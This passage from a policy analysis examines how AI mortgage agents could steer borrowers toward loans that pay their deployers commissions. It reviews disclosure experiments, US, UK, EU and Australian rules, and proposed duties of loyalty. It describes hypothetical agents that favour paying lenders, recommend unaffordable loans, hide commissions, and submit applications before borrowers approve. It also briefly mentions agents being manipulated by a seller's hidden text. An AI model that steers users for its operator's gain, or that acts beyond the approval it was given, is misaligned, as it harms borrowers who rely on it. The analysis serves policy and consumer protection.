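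The same researchers repeated the experiment with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers saw the prices of comparable homes and the tax-assessed value, and estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict. Further studies in that paper found two reasons why disclosure made advice more biased. Some advisers exaggerated to make up for how much they expected clients to discount their advice, although a smaller group became more careful because obvious exaggeration might backfire. Participants also judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first, as if the client had been warned.

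A language model may not react to disclosure as these advisers did, but training could produce a similar result. If disclosure reduces sales and the deployer trains its agent on completed applications, training could favour stronger claims that win back those sales.

### Pressure to accept bad advice

Disclosure can make people trust an adviser less and still make them more likely to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose one of two dice rolls for real prizes. The better roll was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers received a prize only if the participant chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 81% of participants accepted if the adviser disclosed this interest, compared with 52% if the adviser did not.

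Participants who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it harder to refuse, because refusing might imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt.

In the FTC experiment, people avoided a loan when they read about the broker's payment on a form, but in the dice experiment, they moved towards the option that paid the adviser. One likely reason is that the dice adviser was a person they might offend. The pressure to choose that option was weaker when participants chose in private, had a cooling-off period, or learned about the conflict secretly from someone other than the adviser. This suggests that people may find it easier to refuse a chatbot, but the dice experiment did not test that.

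A second opinion also helped, but only when participants received both pieces of advice at once and knew which adviser had a conflict of interest, and when the biased advice was obviously biased. An independent AI agent could give a borrower a second opinion at the same time as the first. Comparing the two might reveal that a loan is overpriced, but it is less obvious when a loan is unsuitable.

Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure had harmful effects in some experiments, while others suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce those effects. They argue that many of the experiments with favourable results make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Human advisers are often biased without realising it.

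*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That is less reassuring for mortgages, where reputation does less to keep advisers honest.

### What an AI agent would need to disclose

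A notice such as "We may receive compensation from our partners" does not identify the lender or the amount, and it gives the borrower no alternative to choose. In the household example, suppose the 7.25% lender pays the deployer $3,000 and the 6.75% lender pays nothing. A useful disclosure would name the 7.25% lender, state the $3,000 payment, and tell the borrower about the 6.75% loan.

| What to disclose | The household's case |
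|---|---|
| Who pays | The 7.25% lender pays the company that runs this agent. The 6.75% lender does not |
| How much, and when | $3,000 if the household takes the 7.25% loan |
| Cheaper loan left out | The same $300,000 loan at 6.75%, with the same fees |
| Cost of the difference | $101 a month, about $7,550 if the household sells after five years, or $36,300 over 30 years |
| What the agent searched | The number of lenders, and whether it excluded any that do not pay |

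The five-year figure is $6,044 in higher payments plus about $1,510 more still owed on the loan. It is more useful than the 30-year figure to a family that expects to move.

The cheaper loan is the most useful item to disclose, because the household can act on it without working out how the commission affected the advice. It is also the item that a deployer trying to steer borrowers has the least reason to disclose, because few people who see both loans side by side will choose the one at 7.25%, and the deployer will lose the $3,000.

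The agent cannot show a cheaper loan that the deployer has kept out of its database. A specific statement of what the agent searched would at least warn borrowers to look elsewhere. For example, "We compared 12 lenders, all of which pay us" is much more useful than "We compared leading lenders".

The cheaper alternative is sometimes a smaller loan. If the deployer earns a 1% commission, it receives $4,000 when the household borrows $400,000 and $3,000 when it borrows $300,000. An agent that recommends the larger loan should disclose the extra $1,000 and show that the smaller loan would lower the debt-to-income ratio from 51% to 41%. It should also disclose that the deployer earns nothing if the household waits.

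The FTC experiment suggests that agents should present every loan in the same way. If the agent shows a commission for only one lender, borrowers may avoid that lender even when its loan is cheaper. The form should show a zero when there is no commission, and a lender's own assistant should state that the lender profits from the loan even though it pays no commission. The total cost should come first, with a note that the commission is not an additional charge.

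The deployer may not know about some payments. *AI agent picks can mirror Zillow rankings without telling you* (Harris and Harris, 2026), an opinion column about choosing real estate agents, warns that AI recommendations can repeat rankings that were influenced by payments. A mortgage agent that consults a comparison site could have the same problem. A deployer that reports no commission of its own should then also disclose that the site may earn money from lenders and that the deployer does not know how much.

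In the dice experiment, people felt less pressure when the disclosure came from a source other than the adviser. A fixed panel beside the conversation might therefore work better than a message from the agent. The deployer's software could fill in the panel from its contracts, so the model could not leave anything out. Researchers would still need to test the panel with borrowers, including in cases where the lender paying the commission is the best choice.

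### When the agent does not wait for approval

Disclosing the commission protects borrowers only if they still have a decision to make. If they tell an agent to "find us a mortgage and apply", it may choose a lender, send their financial details and submit an application before anyone reads the disclosure. The disclosure may be complete and accurate but arrive with the confirmation that the application has gone through.

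The borrower can usually still withdraw, because people remain involved in the later stages of a mortgage. But withdrawing takes more effort than choosing a different lender at the start, and a family that has to buy a home by a deadline may not have time to apply again. The cooling-off period that weakened the pressure in the dice experiment would also have to come before the application.

Advance permission doesn't solve this, because when the household agrees that the agent "may earn commissions", nobody yet knows which lender will pay, how much, or which cheaper loans the agent will leave out. Once it had those facts, the agent would have to wait for the household to approve the choice.

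That pause needs to come well before the household signs the loan. If an agent sends the household's request through LendingTree on its own, LendingTree may earn its match fee before the household sees any offers.

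## Which existing rules forbid it, and do they reach an AI agent?

Lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union wrote their mortgage rules with banks, brokers and comparison websites in mind. Most of the rules apply to anyone who does certain things for pay, so a company cannot avoid them by having software do the work. Whether they cover a particular AI agent depends on what it tells the borrower and what the lender pays for. The rules are much stricter about loans that borrowers cannot repay than about loans that are merely worse than an available alternative.

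### The US ability-to-repay rule

Before making a mortgage, a US lender must determine, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay it. The lender must consider the borrower's income or assets, employment, credit history and other debts. It adds up the payments for the new loan, any second loan against the home, property tax and insurance, then looks at either the debt-to-income ratio or the income left after debts. It must check the figures against payslips, tax returns or similar records, which rules out the stated-income loans that brokers sold before 2008.

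Lenders get extra protection from lawsuits if they make a "qualified mortgage", a loan whose price, fees and features stay within set limits. The strongest protection is a safe harbour, which treats the lender as having complied with the law. Guard explains in *Q&A on the Dodd-Frank Rules* that a qualified mortgage gets the safe harbour only if it is not a "higher-priced covered transaction". For most first mortgages, the threshold is an annual percentage rate (interest plus certain fees) 1.5 percentage points above the average for similar loans.

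A mortgage generally used to need a debt-to-income ratio of 43% or less to count as a qualified mortgage. A December 2020 CFPB rule replaced that limit with a test of the loan's price. The $400,000 loan in the earlier example has a ratio of 51%, but it can now qualify if the lender verifies the household's finances and considers the ratio.

An overpriced loan can qualify too. If the average rate is 6.6%, a lender can charge 8% with no fees and remain in the safe harbour. A household borrowing $300,000 at 8% would pay about $255 a month more than at 6.75%.

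The test doesn't require the lender to compare the loan with others, or to ask whether the household would be better off borrowing less, waiting or going elsewhere. A family that buys points and moves after two years passes as easily as one that stays for decades.

The rule binds the lender, which remains responsible if it uses AI to assess the application. A separate company whose chatbot recommended the loan has no duty under this rule. A borrower who proves a violation can recover up to three years of interest and fees from the lender. On the $400,000 loan at 6.75%, three years of interest alone is about $80,000.

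The CFPB is considering whether to adjust the ability-to-repay requirements and the definition of a qualified mortgage, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). National Law Review's *CFPB Seeks Comment* (2026) notes that the agency's July 2026 request for comments on mortgage disclosures does not change anyone's current obligations.

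### When a chatbot makes its deployer a loan originator

The US rules on pay and steering apply to "loan originators", which include many companies that never lend money. *12 CFR § 1026.36* (2014) defines a loan originator as a person who, for pay or in the hope of pay, takes an application, offers or negotiates a loan, or helps a consumer obtain one from someone else.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.36*, defines "referring" as any spoken or written action directed to a consumer that can influence the choice of a particular lender or originator. A chatbot's answer easily fits that definition. A "person" can be a human being or an organisation, and software is neither, so the originator would be the company that deploys the chatbot.

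The table applies the commentary to things an agent might do. It is an interpretation, since the commentary does not discuss chatbots.

| What the agent does | Is the deployer a loan originator? |
|---|---|
| Explains what a fixed rate is or how to apply | No |
| Displays another company's loan advertisement | No, if it only advertises |
| Names a lender, with no payment from anyone for doing so | No |
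| Names a lender that pays for the referral | Generally yes |
| Selects loan terms to suit the borrower's income or credit score, for pay | Yes |
| Fills in the borrower's application, for pay | Yes |

The line between an advertisement and a referral will probably cause the most trouble. A lender's advertisement below ChatGPT's answer seems to fall under the exemption for advertising. The deployer has a much weaker case for that exemption if the chatbot itself tells the household to use the lender and the lender pays for the resulting application.

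Payment from the borrower also counts under the rule, so a company whose AI agent fills in mortgage applications for a subscription fee may be a loan originator even if no lender pays it. Accountants and financial advisers can generally discuss loans without becoming originators, unless a lender pays them for advising on its offers.

### Limits on an originator's pay

Nobody may pay an originator an amount based on the terms of a mortgage, such as the interest rate. This rule ended the yield spread premium. It also bars pay based on a proxy, which is a factor that consistently varies with one of those terms and that the originator can influence.

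Suppose a lender pays more for borrowers who ask for the lowest starting payment. If those borrowers consistently end up with adjustable-rate loans, and the agent can encourage them to ask, the request is probably a forbidden proxy for a loan term.

Loan size is an exception, because a lender may pay a fixed percentage of the amount borrowed. A payment that rises with loan size in some other way, such as $50 per lead for small loans and $150 for large ones, is harder to defend.

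An originator that takes payment from the borrower generally cannot also take payment from anyone else on the same loan. A company that advertises an agent as working for the borrower and charges the borrower for arranging the mortgage therefore can't also collect a lender's commission. The rule treats affiliated companies as one person, so a group can't split the two payments between subsidiaries.

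### The anti-steering rule and its three options

An originator must not steer a borrower into a mortgage to earn more from the lender than on other loans the originator offered or could have offered, unless the mortgage is in the borrower's interest. This rule comes close to forbidding steering as defined here, but it has some large gaps.

The originator can avoid arguments about the borrower's interest by using a safe harbour. For each type of loan the borrower has asked about, the originator must collect offers from a significant number of the lenders it regularly works with and present three options:

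- the loan with the lowest interest rate
- the loan with the lowest rate that has none of certain risky features, such as a prepayment penalty, interest-only payments or a balloon payment in the first seven years
- the loan with the lowest total of points and origination fees

Suppose the household wants a fixed rate. One lender offers 6.5% with a prepayment penalty, another offers 6.75% with $3,000 in fees and no penalty, and a third offers 7.25% with no fees. The agent has to show all three. It can show fewer if one loan meets more than one description. If it shows more than three, it must highlight the ones that meet the descriptions.

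Software could present loan options more reliably than a busy broker, because the deployer could have a program select them and display them beside the conversation. An agent that gives a single recommendation would usually lose the rule's safe harbour, though that alone would not break the rule.

Under the safe harbour, an originator has to compare only loans from lenders it works with. If a lender outside the agent's database offers 6.25%, the agent doesn't have to mention it. "Type" refers only to whether a loan is fixed-rate, adjustable-rate or a reverse mortgage, which lets older homeowners borrow against their homes. It doesn't include loan size, so an agent could present three loans of $400,000 without mentioning the option of borrowing $300,000. If every lender pays the same fee, the rule also doesn't stop an agent from pushing a household to borrow now.

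The CFPB is reviewing its rule on originators' pay, but slowly. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that the agency lists it as a "long-term action". Elie Greenbaum, a CFPB adviser, said in June that the agency was not ignoring the subject, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026). Repealing the rule would not legalise the payments it bans. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *CFPB Post-Crisis Mortgage Loan Pay Rule Eyed for Trump Rollback* says the underlying statute, the Dodd-Frank Act, would still apply, but without the safe harbours the CFPB added.

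### The ban on kickbacks

The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) forbids anyone to give or accept anything of value under an agreement to refer mortgage business. It covers the lender that pays and the company that refers, even if that company is not a loan originator. Companies may still pay for goods and services actually provided. The borrower doesn't have to show that the loan was unsuitable or overpriced. Violations can bring criminal penalties.

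In 2023 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion on websites that compare mortgages. According to the CFPB's *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X)*, the operator receives an illegal referral fee when:

1. it uses or presents information about a lender or another provider in a way that is not neutral
2. this steers the borrower to that provider or otherwise influences the choice
3. the operator receives something of value at least partly for doing so

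A chatbot that compares mortgages for the user seems to fit. If it recommends the 7.25% lender because that lender pays $3,000, all three conditions are met. If an operator charges one lender more than others to be included, the higher charge may also be evidence against the operator, unless it can show the extra money bought something other than steering. Foley, a law firm, concluded that both endorsements and algorithms could amount to referrals.

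The CFPB's advisory opinion on sponsored rankings builds on a 1996 government policy on computer systems that compared loans, and it creates no new law, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Advisory Opinion Details RESPA Implications* (2023).

The opinion remains in effect. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Clark (2025) reported that September, in *CFPB's 2023 RESPA Guidance Remains in Effect*, that the withdrawal did not include some of the agency's RESPA guidance. The agency's page for the opinion carried no notice of withdrawal in July 2026.

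Neutrality is harder to judge in a chatbot than on a website. A website's ranking can be checked against interest rates, but a language model can describe the same two lenders differently each time someone asks. If every lender pays the same fee and the model happens to favour a well-known lender, the answer is not neutral, but nobody has clearly paid for that preference. No court decision appears to settle whether the operator would be liable in that case.

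A property portal that owns a lender has another defence under RESPA, which allows referrals between affiliated companies if the referring company discloses the relationship, does not require the buyer to use the affiliate, and receives nothing for the referral beyond a return on its ownership. An AI agent could break the second condition by telling buyers that they must get pre-approval from the portal's lender.

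### Licences for people, and for companies

People who originate US mortgages generally need a state licence or a federal registration. A state licence requires at least 20 hours of courses, an exam and a background check with fingerprints. Companies must make sure their individual originators meet these requirements.

A language model cannot take the licensing exam or provide fingerprints, and under the CFPB's commentary only a human being can be an "individual loan originator". A company whose agent deals with borrowers without any human involvement may therefore have nobody to license.

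The company may still be covered, because states also license mortgage businesses. New York, for example, requires registration of companies that solicit, process, place or negotiate mortgages for others. A chatbot that recommends a paying lender may well be soliciting for that lender, but the wording of these laws varies, so a deployer with users in every state could be covered in some states and not in others.

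### Unfair, deceptive and abusive practices

General consumer law can cover conduct that the mortgage rules do not. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. Calling 7.25% "the lowest rate available" after searching only paying lenders could be deceptive, even if no one intended to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

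The Federal Trade Commission enforces these bans against most companies other than banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Act applies similar bans to companies that provide financial products or services. It also forbids abusive practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in the consumer's interests. That description fits an agent that presents itself as a personal adviser while working for a lender. Whether the act covers a general chatbot depends on whether arranging loans or giving individual financial advice counts as part of its service.

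The CFPB's 2024 circular applied the ban on abusive practices to comparison sites and other digital intermediaries. It treated steering for "remuneration to the operator" as a possible violation (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB press release and circular cite abusive steering practices*, 2024). It also covered subtler influences, such as letting users reach one product in fewer clicks, according to JD Supra. An AI agent would be doing much the same if it offered a ready-made application for the lender that pays its operator and only a web address for the others.

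The CFPB's withdrawal of the circular in May 2025 did not change the underlying law, so a state or a court can still conclude that paid steering is abusive. But they can no longer cite the circular as the agency's current view, and a deployer can argue that the law is less clear than the circular made it seem.

Borrowers cannot sue under either federal statute themselves, so they have to rely on state consumer laws, which differ in what they cover and how much a borrower can recover.

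### Who is enforcing the US rules?

The CFPB has done much less since early 2025. Between February and August that year, it issued stop-work orders, closed examinations of companies and ended enforcement cases, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. American Banker's *How the Trump administration has neutralized the CFPB* reports that the agency dropped more than half of its pending enforcement cases. In one of the dropped cases, it had accused Rocket Homes, a property company, of rewarding real estate agents for steering buyers to an affiliated lender.

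A staffing plan that the CFPB (2026) filed in court on March 31 would reduce the agency further.

| Staff | On board in 2026 | To be retained |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 137 | 50 |
| Supervision | 350 | 77 |
| Whole agency | 1,174 | 556 |

The administration's planned cuts would shrink the supervision staff by 78%. These staff examine companies before anyone has complained, which matters for steering because borrowers seldom notice it. On June 19, a federal appeals court blocked the administration from making the cuts immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

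States and private plaintiffs have taken up some of the enforcement work. *RESPA Cases Are Rising as States Fill CFPB Void* (Martinez, 2026) reports a growing number of kickback cases. But the CFPB now argues that the limits on its own enforcement powers also apply to states enforcing the federal consumer finance act, according to Reg Report's *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states' enforcement of CFPA* (2025).

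In a June 2026 speech, Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, pointed to gaps in liability and consumer protection when AI agents carry out transactions, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business group. In the week of November 30, the department asked financial companies, AI developers and others for information about AI agents. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) lists the subjects of the request as the uses, benefits and risks of agents; their data and training; the controls on their actions; and cybersecurity.

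New York regulators have also asked who pays when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). The request creates no new duties, but Asrow said the answers would inform future policy. A state that licenses mortgage businesses could ask the same question about loans.

### The United Kingdom

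UK lenders must assess whether a borrower can afford a mortgage, based on their income after tax, existing commitments and basic living costs. They must also allow for likely interest rate rises, unless the rate is fixed for at least five years. If the American household applied in Britain with the same figures, the lender would have to check whether the $1,906 left each month after the larger loan's costs was enough to live on.

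The Bank of England also limits the share of new mortgages worth at least 4.5 times the borrower's annual income. The $400,000 loan is about 4.8 times the household's income, so it would count toward that limit, but a lender could still make it. The $300,000 loan is about 3.6 times the household's income and would not count.

Mortgage advice is a regulated activity in Britain, and giving it as a business without authorisation from the FCA is generally a criminal offence. Advice is regulated only if it concerns a particular mortgage. A chatbot that explains fixed rates, or tells someone that a smaller loan is safer, is giving general information. If it tells a user to take a named lender's five-year fixed rate, it is probably giving regulated advice, which its deployer needs authorisation to provide. An authorised adviser must take reasonable steps to recommend a mortgage that suits the customer's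 needs and circumstances. The US ability-to-repay rule does not impose this duty on lenders.

Arranging a mortgage is also regulated, but companies that only introduce borrowers to authorised firms can use an exemption. To use it, the introducer must tell the borrower about any payment it will receive for the introduction. The exemption covers arranging but not advising, so disclosing the fee would not exempt a chatbot that recommended a particular mortgage.

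Until July 2025, a firm that sold a mortgage through an interactive conversation usually had to give full advice. The FCA removed that requirement to make it easier for firms to talk to customers. A lender's chatbot can now answer questions during a sale without the lender automatically having to give advice, but a personal recommendation of a particular mortgage still counts as advice.

Authorised firms must also comply with the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. It requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and offering fair value. A lender that bought leads from a chatbot would struggle to justify ignoring evidence that the chatbot routinely sent it people who had borrowed too much. The duty does not directly bind an unauthorised chatbot company. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the duty,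 but they can complain about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

General consumer law covers companies that the FCA does not authorise. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned businesses that this law applies when they use AI agents. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Hiding a payment that influenced a recommendation could be a misleading omission under the same law.

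### The European Union

The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 requires lenders to assess thoroughly whether a borrower can repay. A lender may make the loan only if the assessment shows that the borrower is likely to meet the payments, and the assessment cannot rely mainly on the value of the home. Each member state writes the directive into its own law and can add stricter rules. France generally limits loan payments to 35% of income, with exceptions for up to a fifth of a bank's lending. The household's payments on the $400,000 loan and its existing debts would come to about 43% of its income.

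The directive's duties on advice are closer to a ban on steering than anything in US federal law. A lender or intermediary that gives advice must find out about the borrower's finances, preferences and aims, recommend suitable loans in the borrower's best interests, and give the borrower a record of the recommendation. An intermediary not tied to particular lenders must consider a sufficiently large number of loans on the market.

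EU law still allows commissions. Intermediaries must disclose them, including the amount if they know it, and firms may not tie advisers' pay to sales targets. Member states may ban commissions from lenders, and the Netherlands has done so.

Whether these duties reach a chatbot depends on how the directive defines a credit intermediary. The term covers companies paid to present or offer loans to consumers, help them prepare an application, or conclude the contract on the lender's behalf, but not companies "merely introducing" a borrower to a lender. A chatbot that only passes on contact details is probably just introducing. One that compares the household's options and recommends a particular mortgage does more than that, and the directive generally allows only lenders, intermediaries and their representatives to make such personal recommendations.

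Since June 2026, people in the EU who buy financial services at a distance have had the right to ask for a human if the seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot. They can do so before entering the contract, and afterwards in justified cases. But where other EU legislation has its own rules on explaining a product to consumers, those rules apply instead. The Mortgage Credit Directive has such rules, so it is doubtful whether the right covers ordinary mortgages. Even where the right does apply, it binds the company selling the service, and a customer who trusts the chatbot may see no reason to ask for a human.

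EU consumer law also forbids companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. The ban applies readily to a list of mortgages. But if a chatbot searches a list and mentions only one lender, regulators would have to decide whether its answer is a search result.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, and sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. This covers the model a lender uses to decide whether to give the household a loan. Recommending which loan to apply for does not alone make a chatbot high-risk under the Act, even though its advice may harm the household more than the lender's score does. The chatbot might be high-risk if it also estimates the household's creditworthiness to choose a lender.

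Other parts of the act could apply. Companies must generally make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The act also bans systems that exploit someone's social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An agent designed to find desperate borrowers and sell them unaffordable loans could fall under this ban, but one that merely favours a sponsor might not.

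### One recommendation under three systems

Suppose a general chatbot recommends the $400,000 loan to the household that earns $7,000 a month. It names one lender and says the household can afford the payments, but does not mention that the lender pays the chatbot's deployer $100 per lead. The lender approves the loan, and two years later the household can no longer keep up the payments.

The table treats the amounts as if all three places used the same currency.

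| | The lender | The chatbot's deployer | Least settled point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Liable if it did not properly assess ability to repay. Possibly liable for paying for a referral | Possibly liable for accepting a referral fee, deception or operating without a licence | Whether the answer is a paid referral or advertising |
| United Kingdom | Liable if it broke the affordability rules. The contract may be unenforceable if it came from unauthorised advice | Probably gave mortgage advice without authorisation | Whether the answer concerned a particular mortgage |
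| European Union | Liable under national law if the creditworthiness assessment was inadequate | Liable under national law if it acted as an adviser or intermediary without following the rules | Whether it did more than introduce |

In the United States, the household's claim against the lender will probably fail if the loan was a qualified mortgage in the safe harbour. It has a better claim over the $100 paid for the lead. RESPA allows a borrower to recover three times the charge for the service involved from anyone who took part in the violation. If the lender charged a 1% origination fee, the household could recover $12,000, regardless of the size of the payment for the lead. But it must generally sue within a year, and in this example it had no trouble with its loan payments until the second year.

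The anti-steering rule would help the household only if another lender would have paid the deployer less. If the deployer did break the rules for originators, it would owe at most the household's actual losses or three times its own compensation, whichever is greater. Three times the compensation is $300, so to recover more than that, the household would have to prove what the bad advice cost it.

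A false statement that the household can afford the loan might be deceptive under state law. The deployer could reply that the chatbot gave an opinion based on the income the household typed in, and that the lender reached the same conclusion. The deployer might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence looks weak when the deployer's own model wrote the answer, but courts have not settled the question.

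The deployer faces more legal risk in Britain, because recommending a particular lender's mortgage looks like regulated advice. The lender is at risk too, because under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 a customer may be able to escape a contract with an authorised firm if it resulted from someone else's unauthorised activity. In Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions (2021), the Court of Appeal let a customer undo a pension contract on this ground because an unregulated introducer had advised him and arranged the contract.

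That remedy is of limited help to a mortgage borrower, because the household would have to return the $400,000, probably by selling the home or borrowing from someone else. A court can also enforce the contract anyway if it considers that fair. The risk that a contract will be unenforceable should still make lenders careful about which chatbots they pay.

In the EU, the household would argue that the deployer gave a personal recommendation and so had to consider the household's circumstances and enough of the loans on the market. The deployer would argue that it only introduced the household to a lender. The directive leaves penalties to national law, so households that had identical conversations could recover different amounts in different countries. The AI Act would probably add little unless the household could show that the system exploited the household's circumstances.

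In all three places, the rules are less likely to apply to the company that built the underlying language model, unless it also runs the chatbot or takes the payment.

A small design change could protect the deployer much better. Suppose the chatbot tells the household it can afford to borrow $400,000 but names no lender, and a mortgage advertisement appears below the answer. In the United States, displaying the advertisement would probably not make the deployer an originator. In Britain and the EU, the answer would probably count as general information because it recommends no particular mortgage. The rules on false or misleading statements would still apply. Most of the duties on mortgage intermediaries would not, even though the household would have received the same bad advice about how much to borrow.

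## What would protect borrowers better than disclosure?

A household that follows a chatbot's advice to borrow $400,000 may have little claim against the deployer if the chatbot names no lender. A duty of loyalty could give it a stronger one. People who owe this duty, such as lawyers and trustees, are called fiduciaries, and they must by law put the client's interests ahead of their own within the scope of the task. Disclosure leaves the borrower to work out how much a $3,000 commission influenced the advice, whereas a duty of loyalty forbids the deployer to let the commission make the advice worse.

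### The Stanford proposal

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes this duty for the companies that develop and deploy consumer AI agents, starting with regulated sectors such as finance and health care. Their August policy brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) sets out four obligations, which the table applies to the household choosing between the 7.25% and 6.75% loans.

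| Obligation | What it would mean for the household |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent | The deployer must reveal the $3,000 from the 7.25% lender |
| Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests | The agent must not recommend the 7.25% loan when it knows of the same loan at 6.75% |
| Use data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more | The deployer must not tell lenders that the family's lease ends in three weeks |
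| Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions | The agent must ask before it submits an application |

The first obligation is another disclosure requirement. The second goes further, because the deployer would break it even if the household had read about the commission and agreed to the loan.

Genasci Smith and colleagues take the duty of loyalty from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent owes this duty to the client, but courts are unlikely to extend it to AI without legislation. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and software has no assets to pay damages. The company behind the software does not fit the rule either, because a client must have direct control over an agent's actions, and a borrower has no such control over a technology company. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore ask Congress to create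 a similar duty by statute.

One proposal follows the 1974 US law on workplace benefits, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Under this proposal, a property portal could keep selling advertisements in its own interest but would owe a buyer loyalty when its agent searched for a mortgage on the buyer's behalf.

The proposal applies only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. A household that tells an agent to "find us a mortgage and apply" clearly delegates authority, but one that asks which lender is best and then applies by itself may not have. AI mostly influences mortgages in this second way today, so a law with this limit could miss most of the steering that is now possible.

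### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft bill with similar duties on June 29, 2026. He introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, and it is now before the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) said the bill would require agents to act in users' best interests.

The bill is largely about competition. It would require large online platforms to let people use an agent of their choice on the same terms as using the platform themselves. In return, the agent's provider would register with the FTC and accept duties to the user.

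The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would bar an agent from handling a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. No contract, terms of service or form of consent could waive these duties, so a deployer could not avoid them by disclosing that it "may earn commissions".

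The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Suppose a deployer earns an extra $3 million by steering 1,000 borrowers and would be fined $50,000 (an invented figure) for each of them, or $50 million in total. Steering would then lose money on average if the FTC had more than a 6% chance of discovering it, even if no borrower ever noticed.

The June text would still leave many borrowers unprotected. It covers only agents that users authorise to deal with platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. It would not cover a chatbot that compares mortgages in its deployer's own database, or an agent that applies only to a small credit union. The text also prohibits benefits to the "custodial user agent", which it defines as the software, but a commission goes to the company behind it. A court might overlook that difference, but Congress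 could remove the doubt by naming the company as well.

Other parts of the draft bill are unfinished. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it leaves open who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or is manipulated by a seller's hidden text. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that the bill's technical prerequisites do not yet exist. The bill would have NIST, a federal standards agency, identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and permissions, but Genasci Smith and colleagues found nothing in it that would make providers adopt them.

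### When should the duty begin?

Under Erickson's proposal in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a company that designs a chatbot to seem attentive and knowledgeable, like a personal adviser, would take on an adviser's responsibilities even if the chatbot only talks. In Erickson's example, someone asks about small-business loans on a platform that payday lenders have funded. The platform would have to disclose the funding, and if a conflict of interest was harmful enough, the chatbot could decline to answer and explain why.

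This approach would cover a chatbot that names a lender and leaves the borrower to apply. But companies could try to avoid it by making their agents less friendly, and even a plain list of loans can steer people by its order. For lending, a clearer test would be whether the agent recommends a loan, as in the UK and EU rules on mortgage advice.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) address engineers as well as lawmakers. They treat agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and argue against applying rules for human agents directly to software. They find that current work on aligning AI with human values omits loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want engineers to include both. They also propose that agents explain their actions before taking them, so that users can stop mistakes. Before applying for a loan, a mortgage agent could list the ones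 it rejected, though the list would help only if it matched what the agent had actually considered.

Companies could also promise loyalty in their contracts without waiting for a law. However, the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI models and found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

### Australia's duty for mortgage brokers

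Australian mortgage brokers have had a similar duty since January 1, 2021. They must act in the consumer's best interests when they suggest a loan or help someone get one, and must put the consumer's interests ahead of their own when the two conflict. The duty followed former judge Kenneth Hayne's public inquiry into banking misconduct.

Hayne also recommended that borrowers, rather than lenders, pay brokers. The government let lenders keep paying commissions but banned bonuses for sending a lender a certain volume of business. It also tied upfront commissions to the amount borrowers draw, so a broker gains less by arranging a larger loan than a household needs.

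If the invented household used an Australian broker who worked with both lenders, the broker would struggle to justify recommending the 7.25% loan. The duty would help less if the broker did not work with the 6.75% lender, because brokers do not have to search the whole market. The duty also does not cover a bank's own staff, so a bank's chatbot could presumably keep recommending the bank's loans. A company that ran an AI agent as a business and had it suggest particular mortgages might well count as a broker.

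Brokers arranged roughly 60% of new Australian home loans when the duty began and about three-quarters by 2025, according to industry figures, so the duty evidently did not destroy their business. The growth does not prove that advice improved, because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 and gave many households a reason to look for a cheaper loan through a broker.

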